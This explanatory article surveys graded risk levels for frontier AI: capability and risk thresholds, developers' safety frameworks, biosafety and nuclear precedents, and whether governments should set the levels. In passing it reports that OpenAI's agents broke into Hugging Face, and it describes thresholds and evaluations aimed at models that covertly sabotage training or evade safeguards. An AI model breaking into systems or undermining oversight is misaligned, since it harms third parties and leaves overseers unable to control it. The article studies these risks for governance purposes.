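# Graded risk and alert levels for deploying advanced AI, and who should set them

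## What graded levels are and which decisions they involve

A graded scheme for advanced AI sorts models into levels by how much harm they could cause or enable, and ties each level to protective measures that must be in place before the model is used. Most schemes come from developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and decide when to release them. A developer publishes its levels in a document called a safety framework. Legislators, governments and campaigners dispute whether companies should write the levels, and some want a public authority to write one hazard scale for every developer.

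Setting levels involves several jobs with different requirements, although the dispute is usually over whether developers or governments should set them. A parliament may be well placed to decide how much danger the public should tolerate but not know how to test a model for it. Having excellent tests gives a company no special standing to decide what risks strangers should bear.

### From a hazard to a safeguard

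People designing a scheme first name a hazard, for example that a model might help someone acquire a biological weapon. They then set a threshold, a point fixed in advance beyond which the model needs extra protection. The developer tests the model, typically by giving it tasks related to the hazard and scoring the results. The score determines the model's level, and the level determines which safeguards are required. These might include filters on what users can ask, restricted access, monitoring, or protection against theft of the model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model). If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the release.

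A level of this kind is a hazard level and describes a model, whereas an alert level describes a situation, as the US government's old colour-coded terrorism warnings did. If criminals discovered a new way of getting past the filters on several companies' models, an alert level for AI would go up that day and come down once developers had closed the gap, even though the models' abilities had stayed the same.

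### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Two thresholds for the same danger can measure quite different things. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds, which name something a model can do, from risk thresholds, which name a likelihood and severity of harm that is too much to accept. For biological weapons, a capability threshold could be the ability to give instructions for acquiring one. A risk threshold could be a limit on how far a release may raise the chance that a malicious actor succeeds in acquiring one: by no more than 0.01%, say. (The figure is an illustration from the paper, not a limit that its authors propose.)

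A developer can check the capability threshold by testing the model. Checking the risk threshold is much harder, because risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues want the limit to cover the absolute increase in risk that a model causes, but they point out that nobody has settled which baseline to measure the increase against. If a developer may count its competitors' future models as part of the baseline, each company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

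The paper also describes a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use computation only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Although risk is hard to estimate, Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on capability tests alone, because a capability is only a proxy for harm. Thresholds set without any risk estimate may allow very different levels of danger in different fields, so that a developer spends heavily on one hazard and neglects a worse one. Koessler and colleagues also observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and gave little attention to how likely the harm was. That can make a threshold too lax, or too strict if other obstacles stand between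 the capability and the harm.

Under this proposal, risk thresholds would help set capability thresholds. Someone first states the acceptable risk. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the capability, without safeguards, would push the risk over the limit. The safeguards tied to that threshold are those that would bring the estimated risk back under the limit. The developer can then base its everyday decisions on capability tests, which are far less uncertain than risk estimates.

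A capability threshold derived from a bad risk estimate will be a bad threshold, and AI risk is hard to estimate reliably. There is little incident data, researchers understand poorly why the systems fail, and a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues concede most of this, and therefore say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They also suggest having separate assessors judge the increase in risk at each stage of a biological attack (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, release), which makes it harder to manipulate the total estimate. The resulting proposal is modest but useful, because it makes somebody write down how much risk is acceptable before a particular release depends on the answer.

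### What the Oxford convening wanted from tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards a common standard, and they also considered the gap between what a model can do and what harm follows. *Risk Tiers*, the resulting memo (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025), defines tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which measures apply to systems in each. Tiers are meant to force companies to identify risks and plan responses early, and to let the public see how much risk it is accepting. The memo also argues for standardising tiers because society bears the combined risk from all developers, and that total is hard to work out when each company grades by its own method.

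Most grading so far has relied on capability tests, which participants at the convening thought too narrow. Tests establish the minimum a model can do but don't show its full abilities, and they can miss a model that is strong in some areas and weak in others. They also leave out the people using the model. The threat a model poses depends on how skilled its users are and whether attackers can steal its weights or remove its filters. Caputo and colleagues therefore want tiers to account for users' abilities and the deployment setting. Companies can't gather some of this information, such as what malicious groups are capable of, so the memo suggests that governments provide it.

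A model can therefore move up a tier without changing at all. The memo's examples are a dangerous new group appearing and someone discovering a new technique for defeating a model's safeguards. A hazard level that changes in response to such events works somewhat like an alert level. But regrading a model brings new safeguards only for that model, while an alert could cover every model and everyone defending against the threat.

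Caputo and colleagues would also have developers assign a system to a tier repeatedly, starting before training, when the planned computation, data and design allow a rough forecast of its abilities. Protection against theft must be in place before the final tests because the model can be stolen as soon as training begins. Because every measurement has some error, they would add safety margins that grow towards the higher tiers, so that a borderline model isn't placed in the lower tier.

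Some hazards are easier to quantify than others. The memo describes quantification as fairly promising for cyberattacks, where defenders have long experience and existing systems for reporting incidents. For loss of control, where an AI pursues goals its designers never intended, the range of outcomes is so wide that the memo uses written scenarios instead. A convening of experts can provide informed opinion but can't test whether tiers work. Still, the argument for considering more than capability doesn't depend on accurate numbers.

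### Four decisions

The steps from hazard to safeguard leave four decisions for somebody to take:

1. Defining the levels and the acceptable risk.
2. Placing a particular model on a level.
3. Fixing the safeguards that each level requires.
4. Checking that developers comply, and stopping a release when they don't.

Defining the levels is largely a matter of values, even when the result looks like engineering. The Dutch nuclear authority's limit, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N². That is one in 100,000 for ten deaths (N = 1) and one in 10 million for a hundred deaths (N = 10), so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A regulator concerned only with the expected number of deaths would require it to be ten times less likely. The formula therefore reflects a judgement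 that large disasters are worse than the same number of deaths spread over small ones. In a survey that the paper draws on, the yearly probability that different authorities accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

At the AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, brought together AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants made the same point, warning that expressing a threshold as a number can hide the value judgements in it.

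Placing a model on a level depends much more on evidence. The main questions are what the tests measured and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

Caputo and colleagues describe two approaches to choosing safeguards. Under a risk budget, the developer picks any combination of measures that brings the estimated risk down to an acceptable level, and outsiders audit the result. This rewards companies for finding cheaper or better protection, but it only works if someone can say how much each measure reduces the risk. Under the other approach, a regulator prescribes particular measures for each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think prescription may be the better choice while the science is young, or where regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk, and they suggest that protecting the model weights might be worth mandating outright.

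Those who check a risk level can have more or less power over what the company does next. Koessler and colleagues list several things that could happen when a model crosses a risk threshold. The company might have to notify its board or a regulator, the regulator might have a veto, or the company might need permission before going ahead. A regulator whose permission is required has much more power than one that is only notified, even if both use the same levels.

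The Oxford memo finds companies well suited to managing risk because they have the technical expertise and are closest to the technology. But it says public deliberation and governments should decide how much risk society accepts.

### Laboratory biosafety levels

Two older schemes that AI proposals copy also divide the decisions. Biosafety levels run from BSL-1 to BSL-4. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, explains that the levels apply to projects or activities in a laboratory, according to the severity of the health risk. The choice of level depends on the procedures as well as the microbe, so two projects with the same microbe could need different levels.

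According to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, staff at BSL-1 work on open benches with well-understood agents that don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and the room needs no special containment. Higher levels have stricter minimum requirements for working practices, safety equipment and the building.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) define biosafety levels in a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Its foreword describes the manual as advisory rather than regulatory. Laboratories use it to assess each experimental protocol and choose a level. A separate program shared by two agencies, the Federal Select Agent Program, handles enforcement for laboratories that register to work with select agents, a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins.

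Enforcement has worked less well and has been uneven, even though the levels are well defined. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes federal oversight as "fragmented and self-policing". The program had referred incidents at various laboratories where staff failed to inactivate pathogens completely, but it did not refer two such incidents in 2014 at the Department of Health and Human Services, which helps run the program.

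The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, published in December 2020, discarded both biosafety levels and the grouping of microbes by risk, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021). The manual asks laboratories to balance safety measures against the actual risk of the work. This precedent counts against AI schemes built on fixed levels, though probably not decisively. Case-by-case assessment fits the precautions to the work, but a fixed level gives outsiders a list to check against, which matters more when they don't trust whoever makes the assessment.

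### Nuclear hazard categories

The US Department of Energy grades the facilities that contractors run for it by what a release of radioactive or other hazardous material could do if nothing contained it. Its *Hazard Categories* puts a facility in Category 1 if such a release could have significant consequences offsite, Category 2 if it could have them onsite, and Category 3 if it could have them only in the immediate area.

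The department writes the method for sorting facilities by their inventory of radioactive material, and the contractor applies it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2020) notes that federal rules require contractors to categorise facilities consistently with the department's standard. The contractor then analyses the hazards and proposes controls. Under the rule's appendix, which FindLaw reproduces, the department reviews this analysis and can attach conditions or demand changes. If a new facility in any of the three categories needs a preliminary analysis, the contractor generally can't buy materials or start building until the department approves the analysis. If a facility later violates a safety limit, the contractor should need the department's authorisation to restart it.

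The categories differ largely in how detailed a safety analysis they require. A complex, high-hazard facility may need an elaborate and partly quantitative analysis. For a Category 3 facility other than a reactor, the contractor can submit a simplified version that describes the hazards qualitatively, with controls that are mainly inventory limits and safety management programs. Facilities below Category 3 do not need a safety analysis. In a recent round of deregulation, the Department of Energy's *zero based regulating* (2026) left the rule out of the regulations that were to receive expiry dates.

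Set beside developers' own frameworks, the two schemes divide the work like this:

| Decision | US biosafety levels | US nuclear hazard categories | Developers' AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the levels | CDC and NIH, as advice | Department of Energy | Developer |
| Placing a case on a level | Laboratory | Contractor, by the department's method | Developer |
| Fixing the safeguards | CDC and NIH recommend minimums; laboratory adapts them | Contractor proposes; department approves | Developer |
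| Checking and stopping | Federal Select Agent Program, for registered laboratories | Department of Energy | Mostly the developer, with some outside evaluators |

In both older schemes, a public body wrote the scale, and the organisation doing the dangerous work decides where it falls on it. The nuclear scheme also grades a facility as if its protections had failed. That would be a sensible rule for AI, because a developer could otherwise justify giving a model a lower level by citing filters that attackers later defeat.

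Some features of nuclear regulation don't carry over to AI. A model's abilities have to be inferred from tests, whereas an inspector can measure an inventory of radioactive material. At the AI Action Summit session, some participants told the OECD that frontier models change constantly, serve countless purposes and have little record of past incidents, which makes nuclear-style limits hard to set. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people started discussing its thresholds. The difference in ownership may matter more for who decides. The Department of Energy approves safety analyses because it has ultimate responsibility for its own facilities. Frontier models belong to the companies that train them, so a government would need a law or an agreement to get the same power to approve or refuse.

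## The case for levels set by developers

A developer already has most of what it needs to grade a model: the model itself, the full test results and the engineers who trained it. A public authority would have to ask for access and then find staff who could interpret what it received. Supporters of developer-set levels add that a company can revise a level in weeks, and that competition between schemes will show which methods work. They also fear that a law passed too early would require the wrong measure for years.

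Companies can act quickly, while a public authority that had to consult before each decision would struggle to keep up. In early August 2026, OpenAI's staff spent a few days testing Astra, an unreleased model. One night they concluded that they could not rule out Critical, the top grade on the company's scale, for cyberattack. OpenAI told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. After further tests, it placed the model at Critical on 1 September, as its *Path to Astra* explains.

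Developers can quickly rewrite the levels themselves, as well as assign models to existing levels as OpenAI did. Anthropic has issued at least nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023. After a complete rewrite in February 2026, it made four more revisions by early July, roughly four to six weeks apart.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains good evidence that an early rule can measure the wrong thing. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first specified, did not call for those safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. The company also dropped a rule that testers should spend 1% of computation on drawing out a model's abilities. It removed a required sixfold safety margin between current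 models and a threshold because nobody could predict the right margin with confidence. It also changed the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval pushed teams towards frequent tests when they needed better ones.

If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into a statute, developers would have had to follow all these rules until the legislature amended it. This is a strong argument against putting test methods in a statute, but a weaker one against having a public body that can update its own rules, since that body could have learned the same lessons. A company that can freely change its own rules can also drop ones that work.

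The argument from competition is harder to test. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, predicts that the February rewrite will influence other companies. GovAI hopes they will copy Anthropic's new public risk reports, but worries that some will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic also promises in its policy that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a release in the meantime.

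Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all moved towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Developers therefore seem to learn from one another, but there is little data on outcomes to show whether the methods they copy reduce harm.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's original scheme had numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps these labels only for safeguards already in use. Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid for future abilities, much as the World Health Organization did when it gave up fixed biosafety levels. The policy now names an ability and calls for a strong argument that the resulting danger is under control.

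There are four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports that it publishes with new models. (The policy itself doesn't use those labels.)

A model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. For models that cross CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or something stronger. These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's responses. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and has security controls against theft.

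CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. To judge what the team would need without the model, Anthropic suggests imagining a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. This partly solves the baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues raised, because a competitor's newer model can't make Anthropic's model look harmless by comparison.

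At CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and would advise policymakers on how to detect the most likely threats. It recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require SL4 on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. The scale grades protection against theft from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states.

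Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry standard on its own, so its policy contains two sets of safeguards for each threshold, and readers have to check which set it has committed to. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The February rewrite of the policy also dropped an earlier pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate.

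Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic is most concerned about such systems at AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety.

The remaining threshold is automated research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress and the trend seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computation and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, so effective computation grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the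 factor would be 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross it if AI speeds up research but other factors slow progress by just as much.

A developer can know more about its model than anyone else and still be unable to judge with confidence whether it has crossed a research threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also acknowledged, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had not always noticed accelerating progress immediately and might fail to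 notice it in time in future.

Anthropic sets out its judgements in a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it believes any threshold has been crossed, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), defends eight claims about misaligned models, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

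The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the report if the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger.

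Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request such a review at any time. It must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. These arrangements make it harder for two executives to hide a bad decision, but the executives still make the decision in most cases.

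Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for improving its safeguards, and assesses its own progress. One goal was to develop an automated method that finds jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bounty scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October, nearly three months early. The company describes such goals as public aims rather than hard commitments.

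### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. In each category, OpenAI grades a model as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open up new ones.

OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help, enough for them to create a known threat. The baseline is the tools available in 2021. The threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1, although the two companies are free to interpret "meaningful" or "significant" help differently.

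Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimise" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the revision, welcomes the clearer structure but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a specified level of assurance, which the sections on safeguards generally lack.

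Fortune (2025) reported that before the revision, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Now it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also removed manipulation from the framework and planned to address it through terms of service and monitoring.

Manipulation reappeared a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside loss of control. OpenAI wrote this separate document to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A company's own graded scheme can therefore omit a danger that the company includes in a document written with regulators in mind.

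OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI is now replacing the framework. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. The company had also added monitoring that required about 20% extra computation. By the start of December OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version.

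OpenAI's practices have since changed. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The company was then still working on a framework to codify these practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It also argued for training frontier models without live internet access. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, which is a weaker commitment than reviewing them every time.

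OpenAI still uses the levels High and Critical. On 5 November it graded GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical and limited it to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Anyone who wants to know OpenAI's rules therefore has to combine a framework from April 2025 with a series of later blog posts. Being able to change its rules quickly helps a company when it discovers a new danger, but outsiders can't hold it to rules that it has changed in practice and not yet written down.

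### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattack, for harmful manipulation, and for accelerating or automating AI research. Google added manipulation five months after OpenAI had removed it from its own framework. The third version also includes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

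A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, this is partly a risk threshold, so test scores alone can't show whether a model has reached it.

Google aims for its tests to give warning before a model reaches a threshold. Once a model reaches one, the company has to consider both theft and misuse. For theft, the framework recommends a RAND security level for each threshold, from SL2 for cyberattack up to SL4 for the full automation of AI research. For misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. Google shares Anthropic's reservation about acting alone, since securing one company's weights does much less good if attackers can steal a similar model elsewhere.

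### What the levels mean for cyberattack

All three companies worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, yet they have not agreed on what to grade.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels for cyberattack | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy; three access tiers for customers | High and Critical | One critical capability level |
| What puts a case on a level | The customer's work and the systems it is authorised to test | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | The model's help with high-impact attacks adds severe expected harm |
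| What follows | Fewer blocks for customers in higher tiers, with monitoring for misuse | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Protection against theft at SL2; a safety case before general release |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier | OpenAI's leadership | An internal governance body |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Defense Access is for organisations and researchers who investigate incidents, analyse malware or look for weaknesses in systems they maintain. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the customer has permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic reserves it for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank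 transfers.

Anthropic measured how much the access tiers change what a user can do. Its testers gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A single grade for the model would hide these differences between users, but it would still help in judging how bad a theft of the model would be, since a thief can remove the safeguards.

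OpenAI also restricts its most capable cyber models to vetted customers, so the two companies' practices are more alike than their levels. But a reader can't convert one scheme's levels into another's. OpenAI's upper grade is "Critical", while Google's single "critical capability level" may correspond to OpenAI's High, its Critical, or something between them. The lack of a cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy also doesn't mean that the company considers its models harmless.

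### Commitments that leave the levels with developers

The US federal government has so far accepted this arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", evidently referring to the same text. The six were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip company Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

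Each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattack and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses whether the controls work.
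4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers includes a hazard level or a point at which a company must delay a release. An auditor can report that a company's monitoring works as intended, but the company still chooses what to monitor for and how much danger to accept. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord to mean that the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation.

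The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the free-market case for this approach. It argues that rules made in advance tend to be too prescriptive and to harm innovation, while the accord lets companies adapt their controls as models change and choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audit record would help a court tell negligence from an accident.

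Cato also thinks the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish a company that broke its promises, because they are public. That would give the accord some force, but a company could keep its promises while setting its thresholds very high. Cato itself complains that the document doesn't explain when the government may intervene or with what powers, and it questions whether voluntary rules can last.

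OpenAI's first agreements under the accord give some idea of what outside scrutiny may involve. It signed them on 16 November with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Apollo's terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

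These are substantial powers for a voluntary scheme, and thezvi praises the choice of evaluators. He also points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged access equal to an employee's, and that the agreements give less. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. A company that makes several voluntary promises can also choose which one to measure itself against.

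Developers have made similar commitments outside the United States. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call lacks effective enforcement.

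### The search for a common measure

Separate scales hide the total risk, which was the concern in the Oxford memo, and also make it hard to tell which company is being careful. Anthropic accepts part of this objection, acknowledging in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that asking for arguments instead of fixed controls makes this problem harder.

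Developers reply that they can build the common measure together, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum has published guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities and on setting thresholds, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies can do this work without waiting for legislation, and it can make their testing methods more similar, but the guidance still leaves each member to choose its own thresholds.

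OpenAI has gone further and called for shared thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarises a post in which Altman and Brockman proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also want limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could loosen as safety techniques improve. Under common standards, a company that took precautions wouldn't fall behind one that took none. OpenAI said that pausing work on its most capable models in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

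As a basis for the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the i-th word of a passage a probability pᵢ before seeing it, and the passage has N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If the probability were one in five, the perplexity would be 5, so a lower number means better prediction. In practice models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a developer can track throughout training, without needing a new test for every danger.

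The measure has serious weaknesses, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that its values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI published its own models' results to encourage a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders can't verify them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, describes these problems.

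Companies split text into different fragments and may test on different passages, so a shared perplexity measure would need at least a shared test text and method. Even then, perplexity would indicate general ability, not whether a model could design a pathogen or break into a bank's computers. It is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for harm. Like training computation, it might signal that a model needs closer examination. OpenAI's other suggestion, that the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, is closer to a safety requirement.

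The companies' own proposals also give developers less authority than the strongest case for developer-set levels would. OpenAI thinks society should decide how far AI surpasses human intelligence, although InfoCom notes that the company doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that, in a separate post, OpenAI called for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for safeguards. Anthropic is more explicit. It thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

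## The case for levels set by government

Supporters of government-set levels argue that the people exposed to a danger should decide how much of it is acceptable, and that millions of people can only do that together through public institutions. A company can decide how much risk to take with its own money, but if a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would never have used the model or had any say in its deployment.

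The Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) gives a democratic version of the argument. Some people had told the columnist that only experts have a right to comment. The columnist replies that democracy is a shared project in which everyone may debate how to manage dangerous technologies, whether the atomic bomb or AI. The column also argues that technology executives lost any right to decide such things because of the damage social media did. Unlike the argument from exposure, which would apply whatever a company's record, this is a reason to distrust particular companies, and a better record would weaken it.

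Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds. Developers may well know more about how likely an accident is, but that knowledge doesn't determine how many deaths would be tolerable. Similarly, a surgeon usually knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient, but the patient decides whether to have it.

The argument for government-set levels applies only to how much risk is acceptable, and therefore to where the levels should be set. Someone could accept it and still want developers to do the testing and choose the safeguards.

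The case also depends on what kind of public institution sets the levels. Voters don't elect the staff of a standards agency, so the agency's claim to speak for them rests on a law that gives it the job, published rules that people can object to, and a legislature that can overrule it. An agency that sets a secret threshold on the president's instructions has a much weaker claim.

The argument is harder to apply across national borders. If people exposed to a danger should have a say in it, then people in Nigeria or India should have a say in American models that could harm them, but no US agency answers to them. The Irish Times columnist wants a pact between the United States and China, but expects attempts to regulate AI will probably fail. A national authority would still represent many more of the people at risk than a company's board does.

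Some evidence suggests that voters want to be involved. In an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But the finding combines AI with data centres, which people may oppose for local reasons, and it doesn't show how much risk anyone would accept.

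### What other industries do

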